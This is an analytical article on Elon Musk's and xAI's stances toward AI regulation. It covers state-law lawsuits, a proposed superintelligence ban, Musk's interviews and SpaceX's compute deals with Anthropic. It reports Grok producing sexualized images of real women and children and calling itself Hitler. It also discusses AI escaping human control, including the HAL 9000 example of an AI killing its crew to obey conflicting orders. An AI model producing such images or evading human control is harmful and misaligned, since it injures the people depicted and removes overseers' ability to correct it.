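Colorado's law required developers of "high-risk" AI systems, those that help decide things like who gets a job or a loan, to use "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. It was due to start in February 2026, but lawmakers delayed it until June 30 after objections from industry and interest groups.

xAI sued on April 9. It argued that developing an AI model is an "expressive act", so a state that makes a company change its training data or instructions is interfering with speech, JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reported. The Colorado Sun (2026) quoted the complaint's claim that Grok would have to "abandon its disinterested pursuit of truth" and promote the state's views, particularly on racial justice. The lawyers also invoked the Commerce Clause, which limits how far one state may regulate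 business in others, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

The free-speech claim is stronger for some uses of AI than for others. A chatbot's answer to a question about history at least looks like speech, and a state that dictated the answer would be interfering with it. Ranking loan applicants is closer to a bank clerk's work, and the law has long forbidden bank clerks to discriminate. Colorado's duty applied only to high-risk systems, so it probably wouldn't have changed much of what Grok tells ordinary users on X.

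The Justice Department joined the suit on xAI's side. It argued that Colorado violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent even unintentional differences between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity. AI Law Wiki (2026) called this the most aggressive federal action yet against a state's AI rules.

xAI got most of what it wanted without a final judgment. A federal court paused enforcement, and on May 14 Colorado repealed the law and replaced it with another, SB 26-189, as LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) recounts. The suit probably added to the pressure, but it was not the only cause, because legislators had already debated changes twice and postponed the law before xAI filed.

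The replacement takes effect on January 1, 2027. As of October 8, enforcement was still suspended and xAI's case was continuing, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). The state attorney general had scheduled a hearing on detailed rules for October 26.

### Minnesota's ban on "nudification"

The third suit, xAI's challenge to a Minnesota law, is the hardest to defend in public. Early in 2026, X users used Grok to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualized pictures. Minnesota then banned technology that adds realistic "intimate parts" to an image that did not show them, and set a penalty of $500,000 per violation. ABC News' *Musk's xAI sues Minn. over first-in-the-nation law banning 'nudification' technology* (2026) described the ban as the first of its kind in the country.

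xAI sued on July 27, five days before the ban began, arguing that it restricted too much lawful speech. Some people with no sympathy for Musk agreed in part. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) found real problems with the law because it was not narrowly written. A ban on the technology could, for example, also affect adults who edit pictures of themselves. The Justice Department took xAI's side again, Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reported.

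The court refused to block the ban on July 31 and again on September 4. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the court ruled against xAI in September mainly because the company had waited about three months after the law passed and had not shown irreparable harm. The judge did not discuss whether the free-speech argument was likely to succeed. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* quotes the judge as finding "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favored the state. xAI appealed the same day, and the ban stayed in force.

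### SB 53, the RAISE Act and federal override

A year after the SB 1047 veto, Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. Since January 2026 it has required the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 1, 2027.

xAI's conduct suggests that it can live with such rules. It published a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework" on December 30, 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect and one day after it sued over AB 2013. Its lawyers even cited the framework in their January motion. Complying with a law is not the same as supporting it, of course, but within two days the company prepared to obey one California disclosure law and asked a court to strike down another.

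The difference may lie in what each law makes a company reveal. SB 53 covers safety procedures and lets companies remove trade secrets before they publish. AB 2013 covers the data used to train the product, so a company could reasonably accept SB 53 and still fight AB 2013.

xAI's free-speech argument extends beyond training data. According to Lawfare, transparency laws in general raise First Amendment questions, and the outcome can depend on how strictly a court examines them. xAI wants "strict scrutiny", the most demanding test, which requires a state to have a compelling reason and the narrowest possible rule. Judge Bernal applied an intermediate test, while California and its supporters want a lenient one.

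A broad Ninth Circuit ruling that adopts the strict test could put SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law at risk, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. All three require companies to describe their safety work publicly, which is also compelled speech. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology and 28 scholars and groups supported California in a *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026). The organization's lawyer, Ben Rashkovich, told Transformer it was plausible that xAI wanted no government disclosure requirements for AI. Rashkovich expected California to win, and Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which signed the brief, called xAI's chances "probably pretty low".

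Federal override would go further, because it would stop states from regulating AI. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a federal proposal in July singled out Colorado's law, which the state had already repealed.

Musk's record on state AI regulation is mixed. In 2024 he endorsed California's SB 1047, while OpenAI argued for leaving the matter to the federal government. In 2026 his company xAI told a court that Colorado was unlawfully regulating businesses beyond its borders. SB 1047 would also have regulated businesses outside California, including xAI if Musk had moved it to Texas. A court that accepted a broad version of xAI's Commerce Clause argument might have struck down SB 1047.

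### Does one principle fit the record?

The simplest candidate explanation is that Musk accepts rules meant to prevent catastrophes and opposes rules about disclosure, discrimination or speech. This explains the SB 1047 endorsement and all three lawsuits. It explains the European code especially well, since xAI signed only the part about large-scale danger. It also follows from his 2017 speech, in which he wanted early regulation of AI because a catastrophe cannot be put right.

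X, another of Musk's companies, was already fighting disclosure rules while he was calling for AI oversight, which makes it less likely that he simply changed his mind. X sued California on September 8, 2023 over a law that made social networks report how they handled hate speech and disinformation. Musk asked for his AI referee five days later. X also sued California in 2024 and Minnesota in 2025 over laws against deceptive AI-made election material. The timing of xAI's lawsuits does fit a change of mind, since Musk called for oversight until 2024 and the lawsuits all came later, when xAI had more to lose.

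Self-interest also explains the lawsuits, but it does not explain Musk's support for SB 1047 very well. He could have stayed silent in August 2024 instead of backing a bill that would have exposed his company to audits and lawsuits by the attorney general.

Musk does not oppose all disclosure, however. SB 1047 would have made developers publish a version of their safety protocol, and the European safety chapter involves reports to regulators. In AI, xAI has fought the disclosure of training data. His call for "insight" is hard to reconcile with that lawsuit, because it is hard to understand a model without knowing what its developer trained it on. He might answer that he meant insight for a confidential referee rather than the general public. That would be consistent, but xAI would then need to explain why it wants a constitutional test that could also defeat requirements for public safety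 reports.

Part of this may be the lawyers' doing, since lawyers usually make every argument that could win, and Musk may never have considered what the strict test would do to SB 53. But he controls the company and could tell its lawyers to rely on the trade-secret claim alone.

In 2024 Musk wanted AI regulated like any product that might endanger the public, not only when it might endanger civilization. Software that undresses real people in photographs without their consent harms the public, yet xAI went to court against Minnesota's ban on it when it could have proposed a narrower law.

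Musk's July 2026 proposal that rival companies review one another's models, with government as a last resort, is the hardest of his positions to reconcile with his earlier call for a referee. It concerns the same catastrophic risks but leaves most of the oversight to the companies themselves. SB 1047 would have given that job to outside auditors and a state official with the power to sue. Musk's support for binding safety rules therefore seems to have weakened since 2024, even though xAI remains a signatory to the European safety chapter.

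## What Musk says about building superintelligence

Ansari's third demand was a ban on superintelligence. As far as is publicly known, Musk has never supported one, and in July 2026 he said people probably shouldn't stop AI even if they could. He also thinks AI might wipe out humanity. He has explained in several interviews how he reconciles these views, and those explanations are much better evidence of what he thinks about a ban than his five-word reply to Ansari.

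### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the 2023 pause letter, published a Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which governments should not lift until two conditions hold:

- Scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and controllably.
- The public strongly supports building it.

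Musk does not appear to have signed the statement. He was not among the prominent signatories when the institute published it, and there is no good evidence that he signed later. Yoshua Bengio and Steve Wozniak, who had signed the 2023 letter with him, also signed this statement.

Musk's missing signature doesn't prove much, since people ignore petitions for many reasons. But he has since said that humans are unlikely to control an AI far smarter than they are. If he is right, scientists could never honestly agree that superintelligence is controllable, and the prohibition would never be lifted. Many people who believed that would sign at once, but Musk doesn't think anyone can make a prohibition work.

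### "Let's enjoy the ride"

He made that case most fully in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), which its editor-in-chief, Zanny Minton Beddoes, conducted at a Tesla factory in Texas on July 20, 2026. He guessed that AI would exceed the combined intelligence of all humans in about five years. He thought humans would probably no longer be in charge within ten years, just as nobody would expect chimpanzees to be in charge of people. He called it "an exercise in vanity" to imagine that he could control such an AI himself.

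Minton Beddoes reminded Musk that in 2023 he had asked for a slowdown. He answered that he had been one of about 500 signatories, less than half the number Fortune counted when the news broke. When she asked whether he had changed his mind, he said he still saw some risk but had decided to look on the bright side, because he could see no way to stop the momentum of AI and robots. "Let's enjoy the ride, is my philosophy at this point," he said.

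Musk made two claims here that count against a ban. The first was that nobody can stop AI: "Even if I wanted to stop it, I couldn't." If so, a ban would be futile. The second was that people probably shouldn't press a stop button even if one existed, because he thought AI would most likely bring "incredible abundance for all". That would make a ban undesirable even if Congress could enforce it. He was less sure of this second claim, which he introduced as something he thinks "at times". It is still the closest he has come to answering Ansari, though he made it more than three months before she asked.

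The claim that nobody can stop AI is weaker than it sounds, because governments can do things that one businessman can't. Musk cannot stop AI alone, but Ansari wanted Congress to act. In the same interview, Musk acknowledged that governments have this power and said the US government should have been able to use the threat of export controls, as it did, to hold back Anthropic's Mythos model because of its hacking abilities. He also explained that AI companies depend on chips and electricity, and inspectors could track both.

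His better argument is about Chinese companies, which Congress cannot regulate. He thought there was a good chance that they would lead the field at some point, since China already produces more electricity than the United States, Europe and India combined.

Musk wanted Chinese companies to take part in his proposed peer review for AI safety. Each company would get a week or two to test a rival's new model over an internet connection, so no company would have to hand its model to a competitor. If a developer ignored a serious danger, the others would alert Washington and Beijing, according to The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*. Asked how soon this should happen, he agreed that it should happen immediately.

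This plan would be quick to try, and it includes the country that opponents of an American ban worry about most. But the companies would share warnings without agreeing to any limits. A developer could build something smarter than every human and release it two weeks later if its competitors found no fault with it. Musk could also have started on a smaller scale by joining the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group through which six large companies already shared information about threats, though not their unreleased models. Quiroz-Gutierrez pointed out that xAI was not a member.

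### How likely Musk thinks a catastrophe is

Musk has put numbers on the danger several times.

| Date | Occasion | Musk's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Abundance Summit, California | About 10% or 20% that AI ends humanity |
| October 2024 | Investment conference, Riyadh | 10% to 20% that AI "goes bad" |
| February 2025 | Joe Rogan's podcast | 20% chance of annihilation |
| March 2025 | Senator Ted Cruz's podcast | 10% to 20% that killer robots wipe out humanity |
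| July 2026 | The Economist interview | "Not zero", with no figure |
| October 2026 | Walter Isaacson's podcast | The risk remains, with no figure |

These figures are guesses with no published calculation behind them, and "goes bad" could cover many outcomes short of extinction. Musk's estimate of the danger doesn't seem to have fallen much before he stopped giving figures, even though he went from asking for a pause to building one of the largest AI companies. He has clearly changed his mind about what people should do about the danger.

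Minton Beddoes pressed him on the number by asking whether he would board one of his own rockets if it had a 10% to 20% chance of blowing up. He replied, "Yes, but let's say you can't do anything about it." It is unclear whether the "yes" meant that he would board. He had already said that in the long run we are all dead and the universe will end in a thin gray soup, and she pointed out that ten years is not very long.

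Her question is a good one because, taken literally, a 10% chance of killing eight billion people means 800 million expected deaths. A ban that lowered the risk to 9% would save an expected 80 million lives. Someone who accepts Musk's figures can oppose a ban only if they think it would hardly reduce the risk, or that the benefits of superintelligence justify the risk. Musk seems to believe both to some degree.

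Musk may also just want to see what happens. In July 2025, he said he would still want to be there to see it even if AI proved bad for humanity (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*). He said this a year before he told The Economist to enjoy the ride, so his fatalism is not a reaction to anything that happened in 2026. The Economist thought his optimism "conveniently serves his own interests". It does, but he could still be sincere.

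### The argument for building it first

In August 2026, Musk told his employees that AI would inevitably become too advanced for humans to control, and that this was why SpaceX had to build it before other companies did. He was holding his first meeting with the whole staff, shortly after SpaceX bought Cursor, which makes a coding tool, for $60 billion. Landymore (2026) reports this in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, citing The Information, a technology news site.

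Landymore thought this made no sense, because if AI will escape human control whoever builds it, it shouldn't matter who is first. He compared Musk to someone who thinks nuclear war is certain and concludes that he should build the biggest bomb.

That criticism is fair to the remarks as The Information reported them, but Musk has explained some of the missing reasoning elsewhere. On October 20, his biographer Walter Isaacson asked him on a podcast how he had gone from calling for a pause to building large models. In 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), a Chinese translation of parts of the conversation, Musk answers that no individual can halt a global race, so a person can only watch or take part, and that someone who takes part might at least be able to correct the technology from the inside.

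Put together, his argument probably goes like this:

1. Somebody will build superintelligence, whatever Musk does.
2. Humans will not be able to control it.
3. The way its developers train it will still influence how it treats people.
4. The company that gets there first will have the most influence over what happens next.
5. Musk's company would give it better values than other companies would.

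It follows that Musk's company should try to be first. This is at least coherent, since most parents think a child's upbringing matters even though they can't control the child once grown.

Musk believes developers should train an AI to seek the truth and be curious about the universe. He told Isaacson that an AI could go mad if its developers made it accept two contradictory claims. His example was HAL 9000, the ship's computer in Arthur C. Clarke's *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL had orders to deliver the crew to their destination and to hide the mission's purpose from them, so it decided to deliver them dead.

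Honesty is a good thing to want in an AI, but an honest and curious AI would not necessarily be kind. Biologists are very curious about mice, and they still harm them in experiments. In the same podcast, Musk reportedly compared humanity's future to that of chimpanzees in a nature reserve, whom people mostly watch from a distance and leave alone. That would be better than extinction, but humans would have no say in the limits placed on them.

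The importance of being first is harder to defend. If nobody can stop AI development, nobody can stop the company in second place, and its superintelligence might arrive a few months later with worse values. Being first would only be decisive if the first superintelligence prevented anyone from building another. That would amount to a ban on superintelligence enforced by a machine that no one elected or controls, which seems more drastic than a ban enforced by Congress.

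There is also little reason to think Musk's company would do the job best. Landymore noted that Grok has called itself an incarnation of Adolf Hitler, and early in 2026 X users had it undress real women and children in photographs. In July, Musk himself called Anthropic's Dario Amodei "a very principled person" and said that no one he had met at the company had set off his "evil detector". If he meant it, he has less reason to try to overtake Anthropic, which he considered the leader.

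The most serious objection is that acting on the argument speeds up the race it describes as dangerous. Every developer can reason the same way, and each new competitor gives the others less time for safety work. Suppose, for illustration, that other companies' superintelligence would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and Musk's only 10%, and that by joining the race he gets a one-in-four chance of winning it. If nothing else changed, the overall risk would fall from 20% to 17.5%. But if the extra competition made every company, including his, rush enough to add three percentage points of risk, the total would be 20.5%, higher than if he had stayed out. In this example, an increase of just 2.5 points would cancel the benefit of his joining.

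Musk told The Economist that he had helped create OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, and that Anthropic's founders then left OpenAI to start their own company. He said his actions seemed to have "really accelerated AI", although he had never intended that. As he saw it, he could either mope over the result or take part himself. One could just as easily conclude from this history that founding another AI company was a bad idea.

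A defender of Musk could reply that one more company makes little difference now that so many are racing. That was probably less true in 2015, when he co-founded OpenAI, than in 2026, when his company was behind the leaders.

### The name SpaceXSI

On October 4 Musk said he would rename SpaceXAI as SpaceXSI, with "SI" standing for "super intelligence". An X user had suggested the new name, and Musk replied, "Yes, we will make that change." Earlier that morning he had described SpaceX as a superintelligence company. Constantin reported that Musk gave no date for the change, which would give the business its third name of the year.

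Musk was following President Trump, whose September 29 order told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order gave Trump's science adviser until November 28 to propose a legal definition. In the meantime, the new term covered everything US law already called AI, including ordinary systems such as spam filters.

This could confuse the debate about a ban. If "superintelligence" officially means any AI, a ban on superintelligence sounds like a ban on all AI, and a politician who wants one sounds absurd. The order cannot change what the Sanders and Casar bill would prohibit, because the bill has its own definition and a statute overrides an executive order. But voters are more likely to hear the word "superintelligence" than to read the bill's definition of it.

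### The claim that superintelligence "has arrived"

On November 22, eighteen days after Ansari's post, Musk apparently announced that the superintelligence she wanted to ban already existed. "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity", he reportedly wrote in a reply to Liv Boeree, a former poker champion who makes videos about AI risk. The quotation comes from *Welcome to the Singularity* (srmanuel, 2026), a post on the forum Free Republic that credits the news outlet Ticker. The post is a poor source for exact words, but the sentiment is consistent with Musk's July post, "We are in the Singularity". The singularity is the point at which AI improves too fast for people to predict or control.

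He probably didn't mean it as a careful technical judgment. According to the forum post, he also welcomed people to the singularity because of a claimed improvement in the safety of Tesla's driving software, but a superhuman driver could still be useless at chemistry or law. Only four months earlier, he thought AI was about five years from exceeding the sum of human intelligence, although that is harder than exceeding the intelligence of individual people.

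If Musk was right and a model in use in November 2026 beat humans in most domains, that model would be illegal under the definition in the Sanders and Casar bill. Lawmakers usually discuss the ban as a preventive measure, but here it would apply to an existing model. The developer would have to withdraw it from customers, and the new federal department would supervise its destruction. The Constitution forbids Congress to punish people for acts that were legal at the time, so nobody would go to prison for having built the model before the law took effect. Running it afterward would be an offense punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

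The ban would also be much harder to pass. Voters give up nothing today by outlawing a machine that doesn't exist, whereas a recall would take away a tool that people already use at work. On the other hand, the argument for preventing superintelligence because it might destroy humanity on arrival would look weaker, since humanity would have survived. Supporters of the ban could answer that the danger comes from the next few versions, and they might be right.

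Musk did not say which system he meant. The bill would take the product he described off the market, whether he meant only a competitor's system or also his own, Grok. A court would test the system itself rather than rely on Musk's description, but a prosecutor could quote the post.

### Grok's position and the contracts with Anthropic

According to IBTimes UK, Musk said on November 10 that Grok 4.8, which SpaceXAI had not yet released, was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. He predicted that Grok 5 would surpass Opus 5.5 within two or three months.

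A day later the same outlet reported Musk's sarcastic remark that Anthropic might create the very superintelligence it fears. The remark applies at least as well to Musk, who fears that AI will escape human control and tells his staff to build it first. His opinion of Anthropic also changes often. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) reports that he once called its AI "misanthropic and evil". He then praised its people in July and backed Amodei's slowdown in September.

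Anthropic is also probably Musk's biggest customer. SpaceX owns the Colossus data centers in Memphis and rents much of their computing power to other AI companies. It disclosed its first agreements with Anthropic when it filed to go public in May (passage reproduced in Willison, 2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) added up the payments. Anthropic's filing of October 26 describes a much larger arrangement, and *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two sets of terms.

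| | SpaceX's June prospectus | Anthropic's October filing |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly price at full delivery | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Total | About $45 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| Runs until | May 2029 | 2029, month not stated |
| When either side can first give notice | After three months | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Notice period | 90 days | 90 days |

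Some reports in November still used the outdated figure of $1.25 billion a month. Anthropic expected SpaceX to deliver all the capacity in December. At $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would pay about $37 billion a year, roughly twice SpaceX's revenue in 2025.

SpaceX is not guaranteed the full $120.5 billion, however. If Anthropic gave notice as early as possible, the first agreement would end in early April 2027 and the second by the end of May. From December through March, Anthropic would have paid a little over $12 billion, about a tenth of the maximum.

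One customer supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, or about $5 billion. SpaceX did not name the customer, but Cape Fear Advisors cited a Bloomberg report that it was Anthropic. SpaceX also made its first profit as a public company that quarter because of its AI business, according to Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic's $750 Billion Compute Bill, SpaceX's AI Profit*.

These contracts make it harder to accept that Musk is powerless to slow AI down. Either SpaceX or Anthropic can end them on 90 days' notice, and Musk said in May that SpaceX had asked for the short term. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that the agreements could end before Anthropic's replacement capacity is ready. From January, Musk could therefore take a large amount of computing power away from the company he considers the leader in AI and leave it short for months.

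That would not stop AI and might not even slow it, because another company could rent the chips or SpaceXAI could use them for Grok. But between June and October, when Musk called AI unstoppable and then endorsed a slowdown, his company more than doubled the monthly value of its sales to Anthropic.

### How a pause would affect Musk's companies

A pause would give Musk's SpaceXAI, which is behind in developing models, time to catch up. But it would also hurt SpaceX's sales of computing power, because demand for it depends on the AI race.

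SpaceXAI would gain from a pause only if the law let it keep training up to the level of today's best models, which the Sanders and Casar bill would not. Musk may also see little use for a pause if he really expects Grok 5 to pass Opus 5.5 within three months. But in the same month he reportedly renamed a group chat "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete", and if he believes that, he might want a pause badly. IBTimes UK described SpaceX that month as expanding its data center business and scaling back projects in its AI division.

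The loss depends on how much of the rented capacity Anthropic uses for training, which it has not disclosed. If half went to training, Anthropic could give up that half during a pause, on 90 days' notice, and save about $18 billion a year.

SpaceX would also struggle to find another tenant during a pause, because every company that trains frontier models, including SpaceXAI, would cut back at once, and the shortage of computing power might turn into a glut. SpaceX told regulators in June that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" if Anthropic left, because AI companies were so short of computing power, or that SpaceX could use it for its own models. That is a reasonable answer if one customer leaves for its own reasons while demand from other companies stays high.

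A ban on superintelligence alone would probably hurt SpaceX less at first than a pause would. Developers could keep renting chips to train better models until they approached the legal limit. The damage would come later, when they had no reason to build anything bigger. Much of the investment Musk is planning, such as data centers in orbit, would make little sense if the law capped AI's capabilities.

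If Musk acted only out of self-interest, he could favor or oppose a pause, depending on how the law set the threshold, how far behind he thinks Grok is and how much of Anthropic's rent pays for training. The X user who thought he wanted a pause to rescue Grok was considering only his AI development business, just as a critic who assumes he mocked Ansari to protect his rent would be considering only his income from Anthropic. A permanent ban would eventually limit both businesses, so on that question his interests and his public statements agree more clearly.
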